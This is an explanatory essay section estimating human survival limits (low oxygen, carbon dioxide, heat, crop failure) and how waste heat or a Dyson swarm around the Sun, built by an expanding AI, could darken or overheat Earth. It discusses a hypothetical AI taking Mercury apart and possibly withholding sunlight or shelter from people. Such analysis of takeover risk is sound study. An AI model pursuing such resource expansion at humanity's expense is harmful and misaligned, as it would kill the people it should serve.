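Oxygen makes up 21 percent of the air. Some people live permanently in the Peruvian mining town of La Rinconada, at about 5,100 metres, where each breath contains about as much oxygen as a breath of air with 10 to 11 percent oxygen at sea level. On the summit of Everest the equivalent is about 6 percent, and even fit, acclimatised climbers survive there only briefly without bottled oxygen. If the world's oxygen fell slowly to 10 percent, many people at sea level might adapt, though the sick and the very young would die in large numbers. At close to 6 percent, nobody would survive long. As oxygen fell, the high mountains that offer an escape from heat would become unbreathable first.

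Carbon dioxide is about 0.04 percent of the air. Submarine crews live for months at around ten times that level without serious harm. US safety officials treat 4 percent as immediately dangerous, and about 10 percent knocks people out within minutes. Nobody knows how well people would cope with 2 or 3 percent for a lifetime.

Heat would probably kill people before carbon dioxide poisoned them. Today's carbon dioxide concentration would have to double between six and seven times to reach 4 percent. Sherwood and Huber cite a range of 1.9 to 4.5°C of warming per doubling, which would add up to between 12 and 29°C.

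Other gases are dangerous at much lower concentrations. Carbon monoxide can kill in a few hours at about 0.1 to 0.2 percent, and hydrogen sulphide within an hour or less at 0.05 to 0.1 percent. Safety officials consider chlorine immediately dangerous at 0.001 percent. These figures come from accidents and animal experiments and apply to short exposures. Levels that people can tolerate for an hour might kill them over several years.

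### Why food runs out first

Crops are usually more fragile than people. Rice flowers become increasingly sterile if the air is hotter than about 35°C for even an hour or so while they are open. A healthy adult at rest can tolerate six hours at 50°C if the air is dry enough. A family with warm clothes and firewood can easily survive a summer 15°C colder than usual, but a wheat field can't. Low oxygen is the main exception, because it would suffocate people while many plants went on growing.

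The world keeps only a small reserve of food. *World Food Situation* (2026), from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, forecasts that grain stocks at the end of the 2026/27 season will equal 32.4 percent of a year's use, or just under four months' worth. Over half of that use is animal feed, fuel and other non-food uses. If people ate all the stored grain, roughly 960 million tonnes, it would provide about 3.4 quadrillion kilocalories. Humanity needs about 16 trillion a day, so the grain would last seven months. *Nonindustrial pretreatment and enzymes can yield sufficient calories from lignocellulosic biomass*, a study of emergency food, estimates that the world's food stockpiles would last a little less, four to six months.

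One failed harvest would bring the world close to famine, and a second would cause mass starvation. A healthy adult with water lives about two months without food. Famine would spread unevenly, because China holds roughly half of the world's grain stocks and many countries have only a few weeks' supply.

### From most people to everyone

Killing 99.99 percent of humanity would leave about 800,000 people. Estimates of the population needed to avoid dangerous inbreeding range from a few hundred to several thousand, so the survivors could in principle rebuild the population. Each death also leaves more food for the survivors. The grain that would feed eight billion people for seven months would feed a tenth of them for nearly six years.

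Location would protect some people. In the nuclear-winter simulations, Australia could still feed itself after the worst war, mainly because its wheat grew well in cooler weather. New Zealand would also suffer less than most countries, though refugees would probably head for both. Frost-resistant crops need little land. *Resilience to abrupt global catastrophic risks disrupting trade* calculates that 326 square metres of sugar beet and 18 of spinach, farmed intensively in a city, could meet one person's energy and protein needs at normal yields. If cold cut those yields by 90 percent, a hectare would still feed about three people. Such refuges could last indefinitely if conditions settled at a tolerable level, but they would fail once continued cooling ended their harvests.

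Stored food could last a small group for decades. Dry grain keeps for about 30 years in sealed containers without oxygen, and a million people would eat around 6 million tonnes in that time, less than 1 percent of today's grain stocks. They would also need vitamins and a source of fat. Few existing bunkers hold more than a year or two of supplies, so someone would have to prepare such a store in advance.

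People can also make food without sunlight. Mushrooms grow on dead wood, and enzymes can turn plant fibre into sugar. Earth's plants contain roughly 900 billion tonnes of dry matter. If people could gather all of it and convert 30 percent into sugar, the sugar would supply humanity's calories for nearly 200 years, though much of the plant matter would rot, burn or stay out of reach. *Nutrition in Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios* works out balanced diets from foods like these for a world with 150 million tonnes of soot in the air. Large-scale production would depend on industry, energy and trade, and the paper treats their state after the disaster as a major uncertainty.

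Some bacteria live on hydrogen, which people can make from water with electricity. These bacteria are rich in protein when dried. If a fifth of the electricity ended up as food energy, each person would need about 500 watts. Feeding everyone this way would take more electricity than the world now generates, but feeding a million people would take half the output of a large nuclear reactor. The supply could last as long as people can fuel and repair the power station.

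If the outside air became deadly, survivors would need sealed habitats, and nobody has kept one running for long. Eight people lived in Biosphere 2, a sealed glass complex in Arizona, from 1991 to 1993 and grew about four-fifths of their food. Soil microbes used up so much oxygen that its share of the air fell to about 14 percent in 16 months, and the managers had to pump more in. Rotating crews lived in China's Lunar Palace 1 for 370 days and recycled about 98 percent of their materials. Nuclear submarines make oxygen from seawater and can run for 20 years or more without refuelling, but they carry only about three months of food.

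Sealed habitats, and most ways of making food without the Sun, would eventually run short of parts. Pumps, seals and electronics wear out, and a few thousand people could not run the mines and factories that make new ones. With a well-prepared stockpile of spares, the survivors might last several decades. That could outlast a nuclear winter, which fades in 10 to 15 years. If conditions outside never recovered, they would have to rebuild an industrial economy inside their shelters or die out.

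For this reason, nuclear-winter studies probably make extinction look less likely than it would be after a permanent industrial change. Automated factories could also keep running through a famine, so conditions could keep getting worse after most people had died. The last survivors' lives might then depend on whether the AIs running those factories were willing to shelter them.

In the table, "unaided survivors" means people who have no artificial cooling, sealed air or food made without sunlight. The levels for heat, oxygen and the two gases leave out deaths from any earlier crop failures, while the levels for lost sunlight include deaths from crop failures.

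| Stress | Level that kills most people | Level that leaves no unaided survivors | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | About 10–12°C of global warming | Perhaps 20–30°C | Strong on the body's limits, weak on the second figure |
| Sunlight lost for several years | About 70–75% | Near-total darkness for longer than food stores last | Moderate; simulations and one ancient impact |
| Sunlight lost permanently | Probably less than 10% | Roughly 10%, once the oceans freeze | Weak to moderate; climate models only |
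| Low oxygen | Somewhat below 10% of sea-level air | About 6% | Strong for short exposure, weak for lifelong exposure |
| Carbon dioxide | Perhaps 5–10% of air | About 10% or more | Strong for short exposure, weak for lifelong exposure |
| Carbon monoxide | About 0.1–0.2% of air for several hours | About 0.3% | Moderate; accidents and animal experiments |
| Crop failure | About 80% less food for two years | Total failure for longer than food stores last | Moderate for the first figure, weak for the second |

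## Waste heat and the temperature of Earth's surface

Global warming of 10 to 12°C would make humid heat deadly in most of the places where people now live. Waste heat could warm the planet that much only if industry used hundreds of times more energy than it does today. A simple model of Earth's energy balance gives a first estimate of the increase required.

### How much a watt of waste heat warms the planet

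Balbi and Lingam write the energy balance of Earth's surface as:

S(1 − A)/4 + ½εσT⁴ + Q = σT⁴

The symbols mean the following:

- *S* is the sunlight that reaches each square metre directly facing the Sun, 1,361 W. Dividing it by four averages it over the whole globe.
- *A* is the albedo, the share of sunlight that Earth reflects, about 0.3.
- *T* is the average surface temperature in kelvins, which count degrees Celsius from absolute zero. It is now about 288 K, or 15°C.
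- *σ* is the Stefan-Boltzmann constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ W per square metre per K⁴. Multiplying it by T⁴ gives the heat that a surface radiates.
- *ε* is the share of the surface's infrared radiation that the atmosphere absorbs. The atmosphere sends half of this back down, which is the greenhouse effect.
- *Q* is waste heat in watts per square metre, averaged over the whole planet.

The left side adds up what the surface receives, which is absorbed sunlight, heat returned by the atmosphere and waste heat. The right side is what it radiates. If *F* stands for absorbed sunlight, S(1 − A)/4, or about 238 W per square metre, the equation becomes:

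F + Q = (1 − ε/2)σT⁴

Without waste heat, the surface would have some other temperature T₀, and F would equal (1 − ε/2)σT₀⁴. Dividing the first of these equations by the second removes ε and σ:

(T/T₀)⁴ = 1 + Q/F

The warming, ΔT, is the difference between T and T₀:

ΔT = T₀ × [(1 + Q/F)^¼ − 1]

If energy use grew to about 64 times today's level, waste heat would reach 2.4 W per square metre, or 1 percent of absorbed sunlight. Surface temperature would rise by a factor of the fourth root of 1.01, or 1.0025, which would warm the 288 K surface by about 0.7°C. Today's waste heat of 0.04 W per square metre warms the planet by about 0.01°C. A thousand times today's energy use would add about 37 W per square metre and warm it by 10 or 11°C.

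Balbi and Lingam compared their formula with detailed climate simulations of the year 2100, in which the continental United States and western Europe gave off 1.2 W of waste heat per square metre. The formula predicts 0.36°C of warming for these regions, while the simulations produced 0.44 to 0.54°C. The formula is good enough for a rough estimate, but its predicted warming is somewhat too low.

### Why the real warming would be larger

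The formula treats Earth's albedo and greenhouse effect as constant, but both change as the planet warms. Warmer air holds more water vapour, a greenhouse gas, and melting ice and snow expose darker ground and sea that absorb more sunlight. The IPCC, the United Nations' panel on climate science, counts both effects, along with changes in clouds, among the feedbacks that determine how far the planet warms.

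Without feedbacks, each degree of warming makes Earth radiate an extra 3.2 W per square metre, according to the IPCC. Balbi and Lingam's formula gives almost the same figure, 3.3 W. But *The physics of climate change* (2018) reports that in full climate models, Earth radiates only about 1 W more for each degree. The surface therefore has to warm about three times as much to radiate the same extra heat.

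With climate feedbacks included, waste heat equal to 1 percent of absorbed sunlight would warm Earth by more than 2°C instead of 0.7°C. Warming of 10°C would take about 10 W per square metre, which is 270 times today's energy use, or about eight doublings. Without feedbacks, it would take more than 900 times today's energy use, or almost ten doublings.

Multiplying by three works only for fairly small changes, because feedbacks grow stronger in a hot climate. Much of Earth's heat now escapes through a "window", a range of infrared wavelengths that water vapour barely absorbs. *Bridging Clarity and Accuracy* (2025) modelled cloudless air over seas at temperatures from 260 to 330 K. As the sea grew hotter, the extra vapour closed the window, so each further degree of warming sent less additional heat to space. Carbon dioxide partly offset this by radiating some heat to space at its own wavelengths.

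### The runaway greenhouse

Once the air holds enough water vapour, further warming of Earth's surface doesn't increase the heat that escapes to space. Goldblatt and Watson (2012) explain why in *The Runaway Greenhouse*. When the lower atmosphere is thick with vapour, heat can escape to space only from high up, where the air is thinner. The temperature there hardly depends on the surface temperature. If the surface warms, more water evaporates into the lower atmosphere, but the upper atmosphere keeps radiating heat at the same rate.

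If heat arrives faster than this maximum rate, the surface keeps warming and the oceans keep evaporating. Warming stops only at about 1,400 K, when the surface is hot enough to radiate at shorter wavelengths that can pass through the vapour.

Carbon dioxide could make Earth dangerously hot, but Goldblatt and Watson think it is unlikely to start a runaway greenhouse, even in principle. It warms the surface without increasing the heat that Earth must eventually radiate, whereas waste heat does increase it. In *The Tidal Venus Phenomenon*, Kane and Miles (2026) studied planets that are heated from inside because their stars' gravity repeatedly squeezes and stretches them. They treat this heat as equivalent to absorbed starlight in causing a runaway, and the same reasoning applies to heat from machines. One of these planets, TOI-912 b, may get eight times as much heat from this squeezing as from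 starlight, though its orbit still needs to be confirmed.

Kane and Miles put published estimates of the runaway greenhouse limit at 280 to 310 W per square metre and use 295 themselves. *Absence of a Runaway Greenhouse Limit on Lava Planets* (2025) cites an estimate as low as 276. Earth already absorbs and radiates about 240, which seems to leave room for 36 to 70 W of waste heat per square metre.

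The true margin is probably smaller, because Earth would also absorb more sunlight as it warmed. Leconte, Forget and colleagues increased the sunlight in a three-dimensional climate model in *Increased insolation threshold for runaway greenhouse processes on Earth like planets* (2013). A runaway greenhouse began when average sunlight rose from 341 to about 375 W per square metre. Since Earth absorbs about 70 percent of its sunlight, the increase directly added only about 24 W per square metre of heat. Melting ice and extra water vapour then made the planet absorb more sunlight.

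Simpler models, which treat the atmosphere as a single column of air, tend to give a lower threshold for a runaway greenhouse. Kane and Miles cite one in which 6 percent more sunlight is enough, equivalent to about 14 W of waste heat per square meter. Leconte and colleagues got a higher figure because their model included the dry air of the subtropics, which lets more heat escape, although clouds made a runaway easier to start.

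These estimates imply that a runaway could begin when waste heat reached between 14 and 70 W per square metre, or about 400 to 1,900 times today's energy use. Energy use would have to double only a little more than twice to go from the bottom of this range to the top. The range includes the thousandfold increase for which the simple formula predicted 10 or 11°C of warming, so the formula could be badly wrong at that level.

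A runaway might be reversible in its early stages. *First exploration of the runaway greenhouse transition with a GCM* (Chaverot, Bolmont and Turbet, 2023) simulated a runaway on an ocean planet by raising average sunlight to 400 W per square metre. After the surface reached 96°C, reducing the sunlight to 375 W did not stop the warming, but reducing it to 350 W cooled the planet and its water vapour condensed again. Earth receives about 340 W, so it would probably cool too if the machines stopped. Reducing their heat to just below the level that had started the runaway would not be enough.

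### Why faster growth brings the limit so much closer

Balbi and Lingam find that a planet whose energy use grows by 1 percent a year would lose its habitable conditions within about 1,000 years. They count from a level of energy use like humanity's in 1800, about a thirtieth of what it is now. The time comes from a short formula:

t ≈ (1/a) × ln(P/P₀)

Here *t* is the time in years, *a* is the yearly growth rate written as a decimal, P₀ is energy use at the start, and *P* is the energy use that makes the planet uninhabitable. The natural logarithm, ln, changes slowly, so if *P* were ten times larger, growth of 1 percent a year would take only about 230 years longer to reach it. The growth rate has a much larger effect because the time is inversely proportional to it. Compared with growth of 1 percent, growth of 2 percent halves the time, and growth of 10 percent cuts 1,000 years to about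 100.

The 1,000-year figure depends on what counts as uninhabitable. Balbi and Lingam consider two levels of warming, 6°C and 42°C. Some ecological simulations suggest that 6°C of warming could make biodiversity collapse if it happened quickly. Evidence on heat stress suggests that most people could survive that much warming, but their food supply might fail. At around 42°C of warming, a planet could begin to lose its water to space.

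Under their formula, 42°C of warming requires about 172 W of waste heat per square metre, more than twice the highest estimate of what would start a runaway greenhouse effect. They acknowledge that leaving out feedbacks makes them underestimate the warming and overestimate how long it would take. Correcting this would shorten the time by a century or more at 1 percent growth, but by only about a decade at 10 percent.

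### What it would take to boil the oceans

Yudkowsky and others often describe an AI's industry as boiling the oceans, but humans would die long before that happened. The oceans hold about 1.4 × 10²¹ kg of water at an average temperature of roughly 4°C. Heating one kilogram of seawater to 100°C takes about 0.4 million joules, and turning it into vapour takes another 2.3 million. The total is:

1.4 × 10²¹ kg × 2.7 million J/kg ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁷ J

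This is slightly simplified, because vapour raises the air pressure as it builds up, which raises the boiling point. Goldblatt and Watson note that some ocean stays liquid until the surface reaches 374°C. The energy needed is still about the same. At today's rate, human energy use would take six million years to supply it, even if none of the heat escaped.

Warming the surface takes far less energy than boiling the oceans, because only the upper ocean has to warm with it. *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration, Part II* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026) uses a figure of 4.76 × 10²³ J for each degree. Warming the surface by 10°C would therefore take about 5 × 10²⁴ J, less than a seven-hundredth of what it takes to boil the oceans.

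The table shows how long each would take at three levels of waste heat. The calculations assume that Earth can radiate at most 285 W per square metre, the lowest limit Goldblatt and Watson consider, and that it keeps absorbing the same amount of sunlight.

| Waste heat (W per square metre) | Multiple of today's energy use | Time to warm the surface by 10°C | Time to boil away the oceans |
|---|---|---|---|
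| 60 | 1,600 | About 5 years | About 18,000 years |
| 238, equal to absorbed sunlight | 6,400 | About 15 months | About 1,200 years |
| 23,800 | 640,000 | About 5 days | About 10 years |

Land and air would warm sooner than the sea, especially near the machines, so many people would have less time than the table suggests.

Chaverot and colleagues' simulation shows a similar gap. Their runaway took more than a century to warm the surface by about 80°C, because incoming heat never exceeded outgoing heat by more than about 25 W per square metre. By then the air held only 1.5 bar of water vapour, while Earth's whole ocean would make 273 bar. The surface would be too hot for any unsheltered human while more than 99 percent of the ocean was still liquid.

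Because warming is delayed, industry that doubled every few months could be releasing waste heat at a deadly rate well before the temperature became deadly. Anyone who relied on thermometers would underestimate the warming to come, though satellites could immediately detect the imbalance between incoming and outgoing energy.

### Solar panels, reactors and power from space

In the figures so far, all energy use counts as new heat, but solar panels on the ground add heat only to the extent that they are darker than the surface they cover.

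Balbi and Lingam calculate this extra heat as:

Q = (S/4) × f × (A − Aₚ)

Here *f* is the share of the planet that panels cover and Aₚ is the share of light they reflect. Perfectly black panels over the entire planet would add 102 W per square metre, enough to start a runaway. But the formula uses Earth's overall albedo, and much of that albedo comes from clouds, which panels on the ground would not cover.

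Goldblatt and Watson give a more realistic limit. They report that making all the world's land as dark as the ocean would add only about 5 W per square metre. Solar panels are roughly that dark. With feedbacks, this would warm the planet by around 5°C but would not cause a runaway greenhouse effect. People would have lost their farmland long before panels covered all the land.

If solar panels with 25 percent efficiency covered all land, they would generate roughly 360 times as much power as humanity now uses. Panels floating on the sea could add power with little extra heat, because the sea is already dark.

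The heat a solar panel adds per unit of electricity depends on where the panel is. A bright desert might reflect 35 percent of sunlight, and a panel 10 percent. The panel would then absorb an extra 25 percent of the sunlight and turn about the same amount into electricity, so the planet would gain about one joule of heat for each joule of electricity. A panel over dark forest or water would add almost no heat.

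A fission or fusion plant that turned 40 percent of its heat into electricity would add 2.5 joules of heat for each joule of electricity, wherever it stood. Power beamed down from collectors in space would add a little over one joule, because some of the beam is lost as heat on arrival and the rest becomes heat when machines use it. Neither source has a natural ceiling like the one for panels on land, so an industry could keep adding reactors or receiving stations until some other limit stopped it. Alternatively, it could do its work in space and release the heat there.

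Some kinds of power station would run out of fuel. *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (Nachtrieb and Smith, 2026) estimates that the world's coal, oil, gas and mined uranium hold about 640,000 exajoules. At a thousand times today's energy use, this would last little more than a year. Fission could continue for centuries only with breeder reactors, which get far more energy from each tonne of uranium, and with uranium extracted from seawater.

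Seawater contains deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen that could fuel fusion reactors. Nachtrieb and Smith put the energy in all of it at 1.6 × 10³¹ J, about 4,000 times as much as it would take to boil the oceans away. The waste heat from an industry that ran on fusion would make Earth unlivable long before the industry ran short of fuel.

Waste heat is therefore a threat mainly if industry runs on fusion, advanced fission or power from space and keeps most of its machines on Earth. An industry that relied on ground-based solar panels would threaten farmland more than the climate.

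### Whether AI is already heating the planet

The data centres that run AI give off far too little heat to endanger the planet within a human lifetime, although two papers published in 2026 suggest that heat from AI could do so. One of them gives a deadline of less than 6.5 years.

Zhu and Zhu get their 6.5 years by dividing the heat needed to reach 1.5°C of global warming, which they treat as a tipping point for ecological collapse, by the heat Earth gains each year. They say that the world is 0.3°C short of that point. Warming the planet by 0.3°C would take 1.42 × 10²³ J. Earth now takes in 1.36 W per square metre more than it radiates, which adds up to 2.19 × 10²² J a year.

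Zhu and Zhu call the yearly surplus "un-emitted waste heat", but most of it is solar heat trapped by greenhouse gases. They attribute the surplus mainly to carbon emissions and call AI's heat "currently a minor factor". Their countdown would therefore be about the same without AI.

The world's data centres used 2.8 × 10¹⁸ J of electricity in 2025, and many of them were doing work unrelated to AI. That is about 1/7,700 of Earth's yearly heat surplus. At that rate, data centres alone would take about 50,000 years to supply the heat in Zhu and Zhu's calculation, even if none of it escaped to space. Counting the heat lost at power stations might cut this to 25,000 years. According to the formula for warming, today's data centres warm Earth by about 0.00005°C.

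Zhu and Zhu also describe a faster scenario, in which heat from uncontrolled AI growth shortens the countdown to four or five years. That would require AI to release, on average over those years, 11 to 23 times as much heat as all human energy use does now. Nobody could build that many power stations in that time. In the first part of their work, *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026), they accept that running computers on solar or wind power adds no new heat, which is nearly true.

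Nachtrieb and Smith calculate that waste heat would raise Earth's surface to 100°C in 1,000 years if energy use grew by 1 percent a year, but in only 67 years if it grew by 15 percent. Their arithmetic is sound, but 15 percent is the recent growth rate of data centres' electricity use, and they apply it to all human energy use. Data centres use only about half a percent of that energy, and would need about 36 years of 15 percent growth to use as much as the whole world does now.

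Other simplifications make the estimated time too long. The model omits the runaway greenhouse, which would begin at a small fraction of the heat that brings the model to 100°C. It also appears to start Earth at about −18°C, the temperature the planet would have without any greenhouse effect, instead of 15°C.

If data centres kept growing by 15 percent a year from their actual size, in about 83 years they would release 45 W of heat per square metre, near the middle of the range for a runaway. This timescale is not far from Nachtrieb and Smith's 67 years, but the growth would require 18 doublings in a row. Long before the last doubling, data centres would need more electricity than the world now generates, so their growth would depend on how fast people or machines could build power stations.

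## Solar collectors in space and the loss of sunlight

Industry in space could grow far past the size at which industry on Earth would make the planet unlivable with its waste heat, because most of the heat would radiate away into space. But it would still need power, and the Sun is by far the largest source. If solar collectors caught enough of the Sun's light, Earth would go dark.

For such a project, Dyson had in mind a swarm of separate objects, each on its own orbit. A swarm needs no great structural strength, and its first collectors can power the construction of the rest. Wright (2020), in *Dyson Spheres*, explains that a solid shell around the Sun, as often shown in films and novels, would not last. The shell's gravity cancels out everywhere inside it, so the star and the shell exert no net pull on each other. With nothing to keep the star in the middle, a small push would set the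 shell drifting until it hit the star.

### Taking Mercury apart

The best-known construction plan comes from Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*. Their subject was the puzzle of why nobody has seen any aliens. They argue that a civilisation could launch probes to every galaxy within reach using about six hours of the Sun's output, so aliens should have had little trouble reaching us. To collect that output, they propose turning Mercury into a Dyson swarm:

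1. Machines build one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury.
2. A tenth of the power launches rock and metal into space. The rest goes into breaking up and refining the material, or escapes as heat.
3. Factories take five years to turn the material into collectors and put them in orbit at about Mercury's distance from the Sun. Half of the material is usable.
4. The new collectors beam power back to Mercury, where a third of the energy they catch arrives in useful form. The mines use it to launch more material.

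These assumptions make the feedback very strong. A square metre of collector near Mercury catches about 9,000 W. A third of that power reaches the mines, and a tenth of what arrives is used to lift material, which takes about 9 million joules per kilogram. This is enough to launch roughly a tonne a year, half of it usable. The collectors weigh just under 4 kg per square metre, so each square metre provides the power to launch material for about 135 more every year. The five-year wait for processing limits growth.

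Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that Mercury would be gone in 31 years and 85 days, and that most of its mass would leave in the last four years. Because processing takes five years, the last collectors would reach their orbits around year 36. The total area of all the collectors would then equal that of a sphere around the Sun at Mercury's distance, about 4.2 × 10²² square metres. Reaching that area from one square kilometre takes 55 doublings, or one about every eight months.

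*Viability of a Dyson Swarm as a Form of Dyson Sphere* (Smith, 2021) describes a much slower project based on Mars, which is cooler than Mercury and easier to reach. A collector there needs about 23 times the area to catch as much light as one at Mercury. Smith's 5.5 billion satellites would take up to fifty years to supply 18 trillion watts, roughly what humans used in 2019. Under Armstrong and Sandberg's assumptions, the Mercury swarm would pass that level in about eleven years. Smith's satellites could not shade Earth, because Mars is farther from the Sun.

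Armstrong and Sandberg mention that cooling Mercury's core could be difficult while the planet is being dismantled, and this may be a bigger problem than they suggest. Pulling Mercury apart against its own gravity takes 1.8 × 10³⁰ J, most of it in the last four years of the project. If only 1 percent of that energy stayed on Mercury as heat, the surface would heat to above 2,000 K, which is hot enough to melt iron. If the machines could not work above 1,000 K, the project would take well over a century.

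An AI might not need all of Mercury, though. Armstrong and Sandberg assume a weight of 4 kg per square metre, equal to half a millimetre of iron, but they expect the real mirrors to be films about a thousandth of a millimetre thick on a stiffer frame. If the frames were light enough, 1 percent of Mercury would be plenty, and heat would hardly slow the work. So although the 31-year schedule for dismantling the planet is doubtful, a fully automated industry might still surround the Sun within a few decades.

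### Why Earth would dim so late

A swarm that grows by doubling blocks almost no sunlight until the last few years. The table assumes that the collectors' total area doubles every eight months and that they spread evenly around the Sun without overlapping.

| Time before the swarm is complete | Share of the Sun's light blocked |
|---|---|
| 10 years | 0.003% |
| 6 years 8 months | 0.1% |
| 4 years | 1.6% |
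| 2 years | 12.5% |
| 8 months | 50% |
| None | 100% |

The Sun's brightness varies by about 0.1 percent over its 11-year cycle. For the first 29 years of a 36-year project, the swarm would reduce the sunlight reaching Earth by less than that. Astronomers would see the mining on Mercury much earlier. By the time Earth had lost half a percent of its sunlight, it would be too late to stop the mining, because Mercury would already be gone and the material for the remaining collectors would be in the factories.

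Real dimming would be less even. Mercury's orbit is tilted 7 degrees from Earth's, so collectors in its plane would pass between Earth and the Sun only for several days each May and November. Earth would lose light all year only once the collectors had spread into many other planes. Collectors would also overlap. If scattered at random, collectors with the same total area as the sphere would let about 37 percent of the light through, and blocking nearly all of it would take several times that area.

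### Whether Earth would freeze or overheat

A swarm of solar collectors between Earth and the Sun would block visible light, but its waste heat would still escape as radiation, the only way heat can leave in space. A complete swarm at Mercury's distance would settle at about 360°C and glow in the infrared. Plants can't use infrared light, so photosynthesis would stop. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Yudkowsky accounts for this when he asks whether an AI would leave a hole for light that its machines had not turned into infrared.

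Earth's temperature would depend on how much of the infrared reached it. A rough estimate is:

T = (gS/4σ)^¼

*T*, *S* and *σ* stand for temperature, sunlight and the Stefan-Boltzmann constant, as in the formula for waste heat. The share *g* is the infrared energy that reaches Earth divided by the solar energy Earth used to receive. This formula assumes that Earth absorbs all the infrared and that the greenhouse effect adds no warmth. The greenhouse effect works today because sunlight passes through the air and heats the ground, but the air would absorb much of the infrared before it reached the ground.

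| What happens to the captured energy | g | Earth's average temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Machines use it near the Sun and radiate the heat evenly | 1 | About 5°C |
| They beam a third out of the solar system | 2/3 | About −22°C |
| They beam away or redirect two-thirds | 1/3 | About −62°C |
| They send nine-tenths away from Earth | 1/10 | About −117°C |

In the first case, Earth would be permanently dark and about 10°C cooler than now. Most people would starve once their stored food ran out, as they would after a severe nuclear winter.

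Earth would be colder if the swarm's energy went elsewhere. An AI that used the swarm to launch probes would send much of the energy out of the solar system. It might also point its radiators away from the plane in which the planets orbit, to avoid heating other machines. If no heat reached Earth, places far from the sea would freeze within weeks and the rest of the surface within months. The deep oceans would take centuries to freeze.

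In climate models, a permanent loss of about a tenth of the Sun's light eventually freezes the oceans, but those models don't replace the lost light with heat. If an incomplete swarm radiated infrared evenly in all directions, Earth would receive as much energy as before, and crops would suffer mainly from the lack of light. A swarm that doubled every eight months would block a tenth of the light about 27 months before completion, and 70 percent only about four months before. Even radiation might therefore give people up to two more years, which would help if they could use the time to stop the construction or store food.

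### When the swarm surrounds Earth

Collectors beyond Earth's orbit would not block Earth's sunlight, but they would radiate heat toward the planet. Earth now sheds its heat into cold space. A complete sphere of collectors would enclose Earth and would have to become hot enough to radiate the Sun's whole output from its outer side. A black sphere just outside Earth's orbit would reach about 120°C. Earth could not stay cooler than the sphere, so it would warm by at least 105°C.

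Peters (2025), in *The photovoltaic Dyson sphere*, calculated the effects of using solar panels as the collectors. According to Universe Today's *A Dyson Swarm Made of Solar Panels Would Make Earth Uninhabitable*, Peters found that a complete sphere large enough for the panels to run efficiently would warm Earth by 140°C. He also considered a partial sphere at 2.13 times Earth's distance from the Sun, well beyond Mars. It would generate electricity equal to 4 percent of the Sun's output, about 800 billion times the power humans now use, and warm Earth by less than 3°C. The panels would need 1.3 × 10²³ kg of silicon, about two-fifths of Mercury's mass.

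The 4 percent is the share of the sun's light that the panels would turn into electricity. They would block more than that, because pv magazine reports that they would cover 22 percent of the sphere. A little under a fifth of the light that hit them would become electricity, and the rest would become heat or reflect away.

Popular accounts both overstate and understate the danger Peters describes. Universe Today's article describes a partial swarm of solar panels that would leave Earth habitable, but its headline implies that any swarm would make Earth uninhabitable. Peters's abstract says that a sphere extending beyond Earth's orbit could let life persist, but would heat Earth enough to require some way of controlling its temperature, whereas pv magazine reports that such a sphere would not endanger life.

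Even the partial swarm might warm Earth more than Peters calculated. He told pv magazine that he used textbook equations to balance absorbed and emitted radiation. If his calculation leaves out climate feedbacks, as simple calculations of this kind usually do, the warming could be about three times as large, or up to 9°C. That is close to the level at which humid heat becomes deadly where most people live.

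The danger falls as the sphere gets farther from the Sun. A complete black sphere adds about 1,361/r² W to each square metre of Earth's surface, where *r* is the sphere's distance from the Sun in multiples of Earth's distance. Estimates of the extra heat that would start a runaway greenhouse range from 14 to 70 W per square metre. To avoid this, the sphere would have to be at least 4.4 times as far out as Earth by the highest estimate and 10 times by the lowest, roughly the distances of Jupiter and Saturn.

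Dyson's original design would have put Earth inside the sphere. According to *Making Habitable Worlds* (2023), he imagined spreading Jupiter's mass into a layer two or three metres thick, with a temperature of 200 to 300 K. A sphere that cool would have to be at least about twice as far from the Sun as Earth is. At twice the distance, it would add about 340 W per square metre to the energy Earth receives, enough to boil the oceans eventually.

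### How much light an AI would give up

Earth receives only about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's light, a share that Yudkowsky compares to $77 of Bernard Arnault's fortune. This is the least light an AI could give up to leave Earth fully lit, and its swarm of solar collectors would need a gap that followed Earth around the Sun. A permanent gap along Earth's whole orbit would be a band as wide as the planet. It would let through about 4 × 10⁻⁵ of the Sun's light (Earth's radius divided by its distance from the Sun), nearly 100,000 times as much.

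Both figures are correct only for collectors at about Earth's distance from the Sun. The Sun is 109 times as wide as Earth, and light from its whole face converges on the planet. If a swarm at Mercury's distance had a gap only as wide as Earth, people would see a speck of the Sun and get almost no light. The gap would have to be about 860,000 km across to leave the whole Sun visible.

| Gap in the swarm | Share of the Sun's light lost | Arnault's equivalent |
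|---|---|---|
| Follows Earth, collectors near Earth's distance | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | $77 |
| Follows Earth, collectors at Mercury's distance | 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ | $2.3 million |
| Permanent band near Earth's distance | 4 × 10⁻⁵ | $7 million |
| Permanent band at Mercury's distance | 0.7% | $1.3 billion |

Most of the light that passed through the larger gaps would miss Earth, and a second set of collectors farther out could catch it. An AI could therefore get close to the lowest figure, but only with a more complicated swarm than the one Armstrong and Sandberg describe. Even at the highest figure, a swarm that doubled every eight months would make up for having 0.7 percent fewer collectors in about three days.

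The gap a swarm must leave for sunlight to reach Earth depends on how its collectors move. A collector in Mercury's orbit overtakes Earth about every 116 days and would take at most six or seven hours to cross the region that has to stay clear. If it could turn edge-on to the Sun for those hours, the gap would in effect follow Earth. Collectors that can't turn would have to stay out of a permanent band along the plane of Earth's orbit, but every orbit around the Sun crosses that plane twice. Only collectors that hover in place, held up by the pressure of sunlight, could stay out of the band. They could weigh no more than one or two grams per square metre, thousands of times less than Armstrong and Sandberg assume.

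Either kind of gap needs upkeep. A broken collector can't turn aside, and a hovering one that loses its balance will drift. Collisions would scatter fragments that keep orbiting through the gap. If nobody removed the wreckage, Earth would slowly lose its sunlight even though the original design had spared it. An AI would therefore need a lasting reason to keep the gap clear.

### Dismantling the Sun

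An AI with long-term goals might try to collect the Sun's matter as well as its light. The Sun holds more than 99 percent of the solar system's mass, mostly as hydrogen, and its fusion releases energy that the AI might rather save for later. But lifting all of the Sun's gas against its gravity would take about as much energy as the Sun gives off in 20 to 30 million years.

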